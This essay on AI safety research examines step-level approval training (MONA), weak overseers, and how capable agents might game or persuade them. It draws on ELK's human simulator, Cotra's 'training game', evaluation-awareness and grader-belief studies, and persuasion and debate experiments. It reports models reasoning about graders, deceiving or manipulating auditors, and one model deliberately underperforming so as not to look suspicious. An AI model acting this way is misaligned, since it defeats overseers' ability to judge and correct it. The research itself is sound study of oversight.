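In 2020 Richard Ngo argued that training agents on the approval of single actions makes training much harder without clearly making the agents safer. Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, defended the approach.

Ngo concludes that an overseer that rates actions in advance must be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a significant margin, because it has to foresee every mechanism it wants the agent to use. An overseer that waits for outcomes only has to recognize a good one, and the agent learns through training which actions lead to it. AlphaGo, for example, learned from a simple program that scored its games. Ngo thinks its development would have taken years or decades longer if its developers had needed to understand the advantages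 of each move first.

He also argues that short-sighted training does not by itself produce a short-sighted agent. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in state $s$. For any such function there is an ordinary reward function

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the long-run value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow. Adding $\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$ to $R$ gives $M$ again, so $M$ is the long-run value of each action under $R$. The same actions are therefore best under both kinds of training, and either agent may have to plan far ahead to identify them. Ngo notes that the equivalence assumes an agent that cannot influence its own training.

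Manipulation of the overseer breaks that assumption, so Ngo treats it separately. He imagines an agent that writes bestselling novels one paragraph at a time, with each paragraph too short to manipulate anyone. The agent plans a novel full of propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and it is influenced by the propaganda it imagines. It therefore rates the first paragraph a little higher, and training reinforces the agent's habit of planning manipulation.

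Ngo argues that an overseer's forecast too vague to persuade the overseer of anything would also be too vague to train a capable agent. The overseer must predict a rocket's design in detail to reward an agent for making a particular bolt months before the rocket needs it. Ngo thinks engineering generally depends on exact details more than persuasion does, so a forecast detailed enough to train an agent to build rockets will probably be detailed enough to transmit propaganda, though he does not rule out exceptions.

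The argument matters for single-step gaming because the agent wins undeserved approval for the first paragraph before it has written anything else. It applies most clearly to an overseer that forecasts by imagining the agent's later output in full. Ngo assumes that the overseer can't foresee what will manipulate it, since otherwise short-sighted training would offer no advantage. An overseer that did notice the propaganda could reject the paragraph. Evan Hubinger, another participant, pointed out that the argument fails for agents that learn by imitating the overseer, because nobody then judges the consequences of their actions. Ngo accepted this but doubted that imitation would compete with other methods.

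Shah agreed that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking, and that approval is a handicap when people can specify the reward correctly, but he argued that they usually can't. A small error in a reward can make a catastrophe the highest-scoring outcome, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to. Most simple rewards encourage an agent to gain power and resources, because these help with almost any goal, but approval encourages this only if the overseer thinks it right. He cited a well-known case in which an agent playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points, which a person rating each action would not have approved.

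Ngo replied that approval faces the same difficulty once it is good enough to train a capable agent. An overseer that approves of whatever it expects to yield more berries will also approve of acquiring the power to collect them. Shah answered that an overseer that saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries would disapprove. Ngo thought the same overseer could penalize the attempt with an ordinary reward, while Shah believed people are better at judging actions than at specifying rewards.

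Despite this disagreement, both were mainly considering an overseer more intelligent than the agent. Shah expected to get one from methods such as debate, in which one AI system helps the judge find faults in what another proposes, and iterated amplification, in which an overseer gains ability by delegating parts of a question to AI assistants. With this help, the overseer would be slower than the agent but more capable. If the agent were more powerful than its overseer, Shah said, one would be relying on good behaviour to generalize beyond what the overseer can judge. He did not expect short-sighted training to produce such generalization much better than ordinary reinforcement learning, if at all.

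Shah's argument about small errors therefore offers limited reassurance when the capability gap is wide. An overseer's average error, like its false approval rate, can change with the agent that proposes the steps. Ngo raised a related doubt when he said that the number of states an error affects is a poor measure of its size. Shah's argument still supports the claim that overrating one step may more often lead to useless work than to disaster, even if the overseer does it frequently.

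### The case for a weaker overseer

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for the case that the 2020 exchange mostly set aside, where the overseer is less capable than the agent. In their account, better oversight expands the range of strategies that human experts can understand, while MONA tries to keep the agent within that range. Their argument that a weaker overseer can be enough depends on a single step being easier to judge than a long plan.

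One reason to expect this is that the agent can react to whatever happens after each step, so the overseer has to consider many possible continuations. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this tends to make a sequence harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length. They add that very long or consequential single steps are also very hard to evaluate.

The more general argument is that checking is easier than producing. The standard example is a finished Sudoku, which a child can check even if it took an expert an hour to solve. In that case the overseer can be far weaker than the agent without any loss. Lindner's remark to Filan about recognizing good research proposals extends the idea to plans. But a plan is more like a partly completed Sudoku, because its value depends on things the overseer hasn't seen. Recognizing a move that leads to a good outcome is often harder than recognizing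 the outcome itself, and approval before the fact requires the harder judgement. A student choosing a proposal also cares somewhat whether it will work, while training on approval favours whatever the reader likes.

Designers have to measure how much easier checking is than producing for each task, but they can also make the checking more thorough. The MONA paper says that approval may come from a hand-written rule, human ratings, a model trained on those ratings, or an AI system that checks a step against written principles. For offline training, it also suggests tournaments, prediction markets and entire research projects. So an overseer of modest ability could spend far more effort on a step than the agent did.

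However, giving an overseer more forecasting power is not always safe. A prediction market may correctly forecast that people will rate a step's result highly without any one person understanding why. In a later update, the MONA team warned against having a human rate outcomes forecast by a highly accurate predictor, because this would restore the incentive to set up rewards many steps ahead. An overseer with this help could foresee that a plan would succeed without seeing what was wrong with it, which is the danger Filan raised about overseers of intermediate ability.

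Designers can also make the steps smaller. A stronger agent can do more in a step of the same length, so a step size that suits one agent may be too large for its successor. Smaller steps limit how much harm each can do and how much the overseer has to examine. But they also show the overseer less of the plan, and a fragment can be harder to judge than the whole, as the partial Sudoku shows. For an agent that operates a computer, Shah advised against rating single clicks and suggested that each step contain perhaps a hundred of them.

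Shah gave this advice after a reader asked whether training would just produce actions that look good to the judges but accomplish nothing. He saw no reason to expect this from the fairly weak agent the reader seemed to have in mind. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on a restaurant's menu when the task was to book a table, but it would see the mistake in the history and could approve going back. He also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action to prevent such errors. This is a good answer for accidental mistakes, but it applies less to a capable agent that has learned which mistakes the overseer repeats, because seeing the history does not help an overseer that misreads it.

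Another participant proposed training with a human rater assisted by AI debaters. The rater would mark down any leap of reasoning they could not follow, even a correct one, and favour several steps that each made sense. The participant thought it "pretty safe" to assume that feedback would remain useful for agents that were below superhuman level and reasoned for less than a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). If the agent were intelligent enough or its reasoning long enough, the rater might become so confused that their approval was unrelated to success. The participant did not say when that would happen and offered the threshold as a guess, without measurements.

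## Does a better model of the overseer lead to more gaming?

A weak overseer offers some protection as long as the agent doesn't find the steps the overseer misjudges. An agent that learned more about its overseer would presumably find more of these steps. But agents can also exploit an overseer they know nothing about, so the effect of a better model of the overseer depends on how the exploitation arises.

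### Three routes to an undeserved rating

Selection is the route to gaming that requires the least of the agent. The agent tries various steps, a few bad ones happen to win approval, and training makes those more frequent. The agent only has to produce the bad step occasionally, and it doesn't need to know what an overseer is. Selection may be all it took for Egashira and colleagues' small models to learn to write "python" for a faulty checker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also notes that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing the reward process.

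An agent can also learn what raters in general like, such as agreement, flattery or a confident tone. This takes some capability, because the agent has to apply what worked on old topics to new ones, but it doesn't have to know who is judging.

In verdict prediction, the agent forecasts how this particular overseer would rate each of several possible steps, then takes the one with the highest predicted rating. This demands the most of the agent, because it needs an accurate model of the overseer and enough ability to search through alternatives. It can then exploit a blind spot even if training has never rewarded it for doing so.

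These routes lead to different behaviour when the overseer changes. Suppose a company replaces raters who like long answers with raters who like short ones. An agent that predicts verdicts can switch to short answers as soon as it learns about the new raters, while an agent shaped by selection or by general tastes keeps writing long ones until further training corrects it.

### The human simulator

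Training may produce an agent that predicts people's judgements even if those people never make a mistake during training. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, explain this with an imaginary vault where an AI system protects a diamond. The system's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences look good only because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

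The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it could not forecast the video correctly. The designers therefore add a reporter, a second part that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on simple cases where people can be confident of the answer.

Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator finds the facts in the predictor's calculations and puts them into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and answers with that. Both give the same answers in the training cases because people believe the truth there. They disagree only when the system finds a plan that would fool people, in which case the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it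 is safe.

If people mislabel some training cases, the simulator has an advantage because it copies their mistakes and the translator doesn't. For example, if raters are predictably wrong about 3% of the questions, the translator can match at most 97% of their answers, while a perfect simulator can match them all. Random mistakes don't give the simulator this advantage because it can't predict them.

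Training on step-level approval makes this problem harder to avoid. The vault's designers can restrict training to questions people can answer reliably, but an overseer has to rate whatever the agent proposes, including steps it does not understand.

Christiano and colleagues also ask which reporter would be easier to learn. A human simulator has to model how a person reasons about everything relevant to the question, while a translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. With a modest predictor, the translator should be simpler, so a penalty on complexity would favour honesty.

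This may change as the predictor grows. If a predictor represented the world through low-level physics, a translator asked how many people are in a room would have to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid objects and finally people. Each layer can make the translation more complex, while the simulator's model of human reasoning stays the same size. Beyond some point the simulator becomes the simpler reporter, so a wider capability gap could make training more likely to produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues call the physics example unrealistic, but they think it plausible that translation is already complicated for existing neural networks.

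They find a penalty on computation more promising, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work while the simulator has to carry out a person's reasoning afresh. They cannot rule out that honesty would take less computation on some set of training questions. Other incentives are easier to get around. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A simulator could satisfy this by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible.

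The report rejects any training strategy for which a plausible failure can be described, however unlikely. It therefore shows that ordinary training could produce a human simulator, but it doesn't estimate how often this would happen.

### The training game

A human simulator doesn't need to have aims or understand that it is in training. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of that report, also considers an agent that does understand this, in *Without specific countermeasures*. Cotra imagines a company that trains a very capable model called Alex on human feedback across many tasks and takes only basic safety precautions. Alex comes to understand how its training works, including the psychology of the people who rate it. Cotra compares Alex to a student of English literature who knows how the professor's politics affect the grades.

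When the raters are wrong and Alex knows better, Alex gets more reward for the answer they expect than for the true one. Cotra notes that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would probably have got more reward by hiding any discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. Training therefore favours what she calls "playing the training game", in which Alex makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible to the people in charge and knowingly disregards what they want whenever that gets more reward.

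The company in Cotra's scenario also rewards Alex for results, so MONA would not reward some of the behaviour she describes, such as arranging events to look successful. The raters would still make errors of judgement that Alex could exploit. Cotra does not think exploiting these errors is catastrophic in itself, since students, employees and politicians do the same to the people who judge them. But she worries about what an agent with this habit would do once people had less control over it.

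### Explanations for auditors

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes applies similar reasoning to step-by-step approval. He examines a version in which an agent thinks in isolation and then prints a proposed step. Auditors rate a small fraction of these printed steps before anyone carries them out.

Byrnes expects the agent to explain its proposals clearly at first, because auditors give better ratings to steps they understand. He then expects the explanations to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally outright disinformation where auditors can't check the claims. Selection could start this process, and predicting the auditors' verdicts could take it further. Auditors see only the printout, not the thinking behind it, and while thinking, the agent would benefit from working through how an audit would go for each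 printout it might produce. This concern applies mainly when each step leaves room for a lot of thinking.

How far the process could go would depend on the subject. In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra expects that requiring Alex to justify its actions would work well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations take little effort and settle the question. In policy, economics and parts of biology, raters have to weigh less conclusive arguments, and the most persuasive argument is often not the most accurate one.

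Byrnes was assessing Holden Karnofsky's version of the method. He reports that Karnofsky answered such concerns by arguing that making proposals look better than they are is not the kind of tendency that leads to humans losing control of AI. Byrnes was inclined to agree, and thought that manipulating auditors for a high score was much less bad than manipulating them into helping an agent escape. He still worried that practice at the first might give an agent the ability to do the second.

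Karnofsky's reply is reasonable as a point about loss of control. An auditor who overrates a marketing plan wastes money but can still shut the agent down. The reply does not help an overseer who needs approval to separate good steps from bad ones. An overrated step can also do serious damage without giving the agent any power. Byrnes's forecast is also uncertain. It rests on reasoning rather than experiments, and he cautions that his views assume future systems that learn somewhat like human brains and may not apply to language models.

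### How well current models recognize tests

Researchers have studied evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, more than they have studied verdict prediction. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed the average difference in internal activity between prompts that suggested a test and prompts that suggested real use, then measured how well that difference separated 400 other prompts. Separation improved with model size, following a power law. The researchers left out the Qwen models, which did not fit the trend, because they suspected that Qwen's training data included benchmark questions.

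Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes within single families and found no general trend with size. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the Qwen 2.5 scores rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion, and rose again to 0.73 at 32 billion. The Gemma 2 scores fell from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion. Manek found no sign that Qwen had memorized the questions.

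The internal signal was also a poor guide to what a model could report. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters had the strongest signal, at 0.87. When Manek asked it which prompts were tests, 51% of its usable answers were right, about the same as guessing.

A model's size may affect which clues it uses to recognize tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied six models, all small by current standards. The smaller ones recognized tests by the prompt's format, while the larger ones more often reasoned about the prompt. Reasoning about a prompt is closer to modelling the person who wrote it, but it still falls short of knowing what that person would approve.

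Training has had a larger effect in at least one case. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on an experimental run that was part of training OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run improved the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers tested whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The share of cases in which it wrote that it was taking such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests.

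Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed this up with a broader category that covered any reasoning about rewards, graders or monitoring that went beyond the scenario the model was given. Such reasoning became more common in tests of both ability and conduct, even in a test where total reasoning length stayed about the same. The model began to write about "watchers" and a "scoreboard", and sometimes searched its surroundings for a grader.

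Visible gaming did not increase as the model thought more about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful reward hacking in training stayed very low over the same period. In a test that gave the model a chance to falsify its answers to a safety board, misconduct fluctuated but showed no significant net change. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the published transcripts show what Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the transcripts show.

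Later training reduced written reasoning about graders much more in some tests than in others. In an impossible coding task, it fell only from 62.1% of cases to 58.3%. In a test about falsifying records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, while misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about graders in the records test or had only stopped writing those thoughts down.

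### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it acts, so Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader and measured how their behaviour changed. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing a task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

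An earlier version of the model from the o3 run broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a separate experiment with the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for the ordinary model and 86 points for a version that had learned to cheat on tests in earlier training.

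The late o3 version adapted to a grader it had only read about, which selection alone would not explain. This is good evidence that some training makes models more willing to act on their beliefs about a grader. It does not show that models form accurate beliefs on their own, since the researchers supplied the beliefs, which were false.

Højmark and colleagues cite a case closer to verdict prediction, from Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos model. After gaining unauthorized access to the correct answers, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Agents can also misjudge how a grader works. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes a hacking test in which agents tried hard to learn how their scorer worked but wrongly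 believed that it would check how they had obtained their answers.

An agent can therefore recognize a test without being able to predict the overseer's verdict. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that correctly recognizes a test of its conduct, but assumes that it should obey a dangerous instruction when the test rewards refusing. Recognizing tests helps an agent behave well when someone is watching and badly when nobody is. Approval gaming requires getting a bad step past an overseer who is watching, and predicting the verdict helps with that. None of these studies reports the most relevant measurement, which would be how accurately an agent forecasts a particular overseer's ratings, especially of bad steps.

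### Two reasons the effect might be limited

A simple calculation shows what better prediction can do. As before, let approval be $A=V+E$, where the step's value $V$ and the overseer's error $E$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent thinks of $n$ steps and knows what each is worth. It can also predict a share $q$ of the variance in the overseer's errors, and it chooses the step with the highest expected approval. On average, the chosen step has

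$$\text{approval}=m_n\sqrt{1+q},\qquad \text{value}=\frac{m_n}{\sqrt{1+q}}$$

where $m_n$ is the average highest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for ten draws and 3.24 for a thousand.

| Steps considered | Share of error variance predicted | Average approval | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.88 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 100% | 2.18 | 1.09 |
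| 1,000 | 0% | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 3.97 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 4.58 | 2.29 |

An agent that can't predict the overseer's errors proposes its best step. As its predictions improve, its proposals gain approval but lose true value, so training on approval rewards better prediction. Perfect prediction reduces true value by 29% here, but the reduction would be only about 5% if the overseer's errors had a tenth of the variance.

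A better model of the overseer also helps an agent avoid harm that it would otherwise do because it doesn't know what people object to. But approval discourages only the steps that the overseer rejects. An agent that can predict the rejections may propose far fewer bad steps, but those it still proposes all pass. Its false approval rate is then 100%, like that of the agent that always used the one bad solution its overseer missed.

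Designers can make the objection stronger by changing whom the agent expects to judge it. In the *Appendices*, Cotra considers having well-informed people rate the answers an agent gives to less informed people, such as those who believe the Earth is flat. She expects this to prevent some deception, but thinks that a capable agent would act as if the best raters the company could hire were always judging it. That would still raise the standard to the level of those raters. Cotra also expects that varied raters and planted temptations would make an agent unsure who was judging it and deter some misconduct, which in the calculation means a lower $q$. She adds that flattery works on almost everyone, and that an agent could look for clues about who was judging.

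Better prediction may also stop mattering once an agent predicts verdicts accurately. The calculation supports this. With ten steps to choose from, raising $q$ from 0% to 50% lowers true value by 0.28, and raising it from 50% to 100% lowers it by another 0.17, at which point prediction cannot improve further. A very capable agent might reach this limit early, because a person's judgement does not become more complicated as the agent improves.

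The limit applies only to prediction. With perfect prediction, the excess of approval over true value grows from 1.09 to 2.29 when the agent considers a thousand steps instead of ten. The true value of the chosen step rises by the same amount, so the agent becomes more useful even as its overseer overrates it more. This result assumes independent, normally distributed errors. If the largest errors fall on the worst steps, considering more steps can make the chosen step worse. An agent that has learned to predict verdicts on familiar work may have to learn again when the tasks or the overseer changes. An agent that can persuade its overseer can raise its ratings above what it would otherwise have received.

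## Does persuasive skill grow with capability, and does it win approval for bad steps?

For persuasion to make approval gaming worse as the capability gap widens, more capable agents must be more persuasive, and their persuasion must also win approval for bad steps. Researchers have mostly studied these conditions separately, the first in experiments on people's political opinions and the second in experiments on judges of factual questions.

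### Larger models and single messages

In short political messages, larger models persuade better than smaller ones, but each further gain takes a larger increase in model size. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages of roughly 150 to 250 words on ten American policy issues. They surveyed 25,982 American adults, some of whom read a message by a model or a human author before giving their opinion, while a control group read nothing. A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points towards the position it argued for.

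Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of model size, by about 0.9 points for each doubling of the parameter count. Going from 10 to 20 billion parameters therefore increased it as much as going from 100 to 200 billion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest models in the experiment, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer a mundane explanation, which is that small models sometimes wrote incoherently or wandered off topic. After the team adjusted for this, model size no longer made a significant difference to persuasiveness. The largest models already stayed on topic every time, which suggests that further growth would add little. The team had not preregistered this analysis. They also had not trained any of the models to persuade, and they caution that such training could raise the ceiling on persuasiveness.

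### Conversation, training and prompts

Some of the same researchers tested that possibility in a larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Science*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

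| Change to the persuader | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in initial training | 1.6 |
| Conversation instead of a single message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect (commercial models) | 0.6 |
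| Instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size. They differ in post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Their persuasiveness differed by more than the 3.2 points that the study's trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

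The researchers trained a model to forecast how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best forecast. This is close to verdict prediction, except that the model predicts a change in opinion instead of an approval. Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

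General capability is therefore a poor guide to persuasive skill. An agent that knows only a little more than its overseer could be far better at persuasion if its training rewarded persuasion. Training on approval may reward it whenever the overseer reads the agent's explanations.

Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Fact-checks rated 62% of the March GPT-4o's claims accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, and 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. In these maximally persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were about 6 claims and 16%.

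The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent facts, more of its claims were false, but it did not become more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. An agent trained to persuade could therefore mislead its overseer even if it has no tendency to favor false claims.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

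The newest experiments compare AI systems with unusually persuasive people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired 6,923 people with either an AI system or a human persuader for text conversations, without telling them which. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

The AI systems shifted opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. They also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. After the coaching, the AI still shifted opinions 4.1 points more than they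 did.

Another experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvasser's firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Much of the advantage came from speed and volume. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and persuaded no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

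These results are compatible with diminishing returns. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared highly capable models with people, not with smaller models, and they used conversation and the most effective known prompt. A model can outperform every human persuader in the experiment even if each further tenfold increase in computation adds only a point or two.

The two earlier studies also agree on the effect of scale more closely than their conclusions suggest. If developers split a tenfold increase in computation evenly between a larger model and more training text, the model grows by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. The 2024 results predict a gain of $1.26\times\ln\sqrt{10}\approx1.45$ points, and the 2025 experiments measured 1.59. The match is partly luck, since the studies differed in country, issues and format, but both found a slow rise without a sudden jump. In the first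 two experiments of 2026, the AI systems' average effect was 13.9 points, below the 15.9 estimated a year earlier for the most persuasive combination, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the issues and control groups differed.

### Advisers who argue for wrong answers

Most political opinions have no answer key, so these studies can't show whether persuasion makes people worse at telling good from bad. Consultancy experiments can. A judge chooses between two answers after hearing from one adviser, the consultant. The researchers make the consultant argue for the right answer half the time and for the wrong answer the other half. Following a right consultant corresponds to approving a good step, and following a wrong one to approving a bad step, so

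$$\text{judge accuracy}=\frac{1+\text{true approval rate}-\text{false approval rate}}{2}$$

A judge with 50% accuracy follows right and wrong consultants equally often, which means a likelihood ratio of 1.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories that the consultant could read and the judge could not. The consultant could quote from the story, and a program marked the genuine quotes. To vary persuasiveness, the researchers used different models and had each write up to 32 versions of an argument. Another model picked the version a judge would find most convincing. In some runs, the consultant instead revised its argument in response to criticism.

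As consultants became more persuasive, the accuracy of the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, fell. Consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more from the selection than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training already made the models good at defending correct answers, so they had more room to improve at defending incorrect ones.

Part of the decline in judge accuracy is arithmetic. If a consultant always wins, its judge is right only 50% of the time, because half the answers the consultant argues for are wrong. If consultants win a share $w$ of the time, with $w$ at least one half, accuracy can't exceed $1.5-w$, so a win rate of 80% limits accuracy to 70%. Khan and colleagues also added the point at 100% wins and 50% accuracy when they drew their trend lines. Neither the arithmetic nor the added point explains why consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more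 than those arguing for right ones, which is the more important result for approval gaming.

With the most persuasive consultants, language-model judges were right 54% of the time and human judges 78%. The consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the true approval rate exceeded the false approval rate by 8 percentage points for the models and 56 for the people. If the models followed 90% of right consultants, for example, they also followed 82% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Without a consultant, the models scored 48% and the people 60%. Both did better with one because it gave them useful information about a story they had not read.

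In 74% of their wrong decisions in consultancy, human judges had failed to get crucial evidence out of a consultant that was quoting selectively. They had trusted a consultant that offered no plausible evidence in only 14%. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts by the same language model did not improve accuracy, because the verdicts shared the same mistakes.

An earlier experiment on the same kind of reading task, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), had more reassuring results. Human judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. They therefore approved 74% of good answers and 13% of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of 5.7. The AI argued so badly for wrong answers that judges may have been able to tell it was lying. In the 2024 experiment, human judges struggled most when the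 consultant argued for the wrong answer. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 80% to 78%, but the mistakes shifted from rejecting good answers towards accepting bad ones. The judges and questions differed between the experiments, so better lying may not explain the whole shift.

These judges couldn't read the story, but they may have been able to understand it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. In six of them, the judge had the same information as the consultant. The consultant was always Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a much weaker model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

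Kenton and colleagues also examined cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have given on its own, which is closer to how an agent proposes a step. That answer was right 88% of the time on reading tasks, 84% on questions without a text or image, and 71% on questions with images. They report that the judges were equally convinced whether it was right or wrong, which implies a likelihood ratio close to 1. The judges could still score well overall because the consultant was usually right.

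This result shows that a fluent explanation can lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. It doesn't measure gaming, because the wrong answers were honest mistakes and Kenton and colleagues suspect that they fell on harder questions than average.

Advice made the judge less accurate even without a capability gap. On the questions with images, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged a consultant that was a copy of itself and was wrong half the time. The judge was significantly less accurate after hearing the consultant than when it answered alone. It wasn't missing any information, so advice could help it less, but bad advice could still mislead it.

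In both studies, judges were more accurate when a second adviser argued for the opposite answer. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy then rose with the advisers' persuasiveness, reaching 76% for language-model judges and 88% for people. Persuasive skill seems to do harm in consultancy because no one argues the other side.

A judge may also be too weak for the consultant's skill to matter. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B judged claims about Covid and climate change. Both judges became more accurate when the consultant was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Strong and weak consultants swayed the Qwen judge equally. A more persuasive agent would gain little with an overseer like this, because a mediocre one already wins its approval.

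### From a changed opinion to an approved step

The opinion studies measure how far persuasion moves a rating, but approval depends on how far it moves ratings of good and bad steps relative to each other. Suppose an overseer scores steps from 0 to 100 and approves those above 70. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, around a mean of 40 for bad steps and 80 for good ones. The overseer then approves 7% of bad steps and 69% of good ones, a likelihood ratio of about 10. If persuasive explanations add 14 points to every score, about as much as the AI systems shifted opinions in 2026, the overseer approves 21% of bad steps and 88% of good ones, and the ratio falls to about 4.

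The overseer could undo this by raising the bar to 84, because an equal boost for every step leaves their order unchanged. If only bad steps got the boost, the ratio at the original bar would be about 3, and the average scores of good and bad steps would be 26 points apart instead of 40. No change of bar could undo that. The larger gains for wrong consultants are therefore more worrying than the size of any shift in opinion.

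A judge can cancel an equal boost by hearing the same adviser argue both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a version of consultancy that averages a judge's verdicts after separate arguments for each answer. In theory, this corrects for a judge that scores everything too high. An overseer could similarly ask the agent to argue for rejecting its own step, though the agent would have little reason to argue well unless training rewarded it for doing so.

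An overseer should be harder to persuade than a survey participant, since it knows that the agent may be wrong and has a reason to care, but this wariness offers limited protection. Khan's human judges tried to draw out contrary evidence and often failed. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), quiz takers earned money for correct answers while human or AI persuaders steered them towards right or wrong ones. A language model was still more persuasive than humans who could also earn money. In the 2026 experiments, better knowledge of an issue reduced the AI's advantage over human persuaders only from 7.0 points to 5.4.

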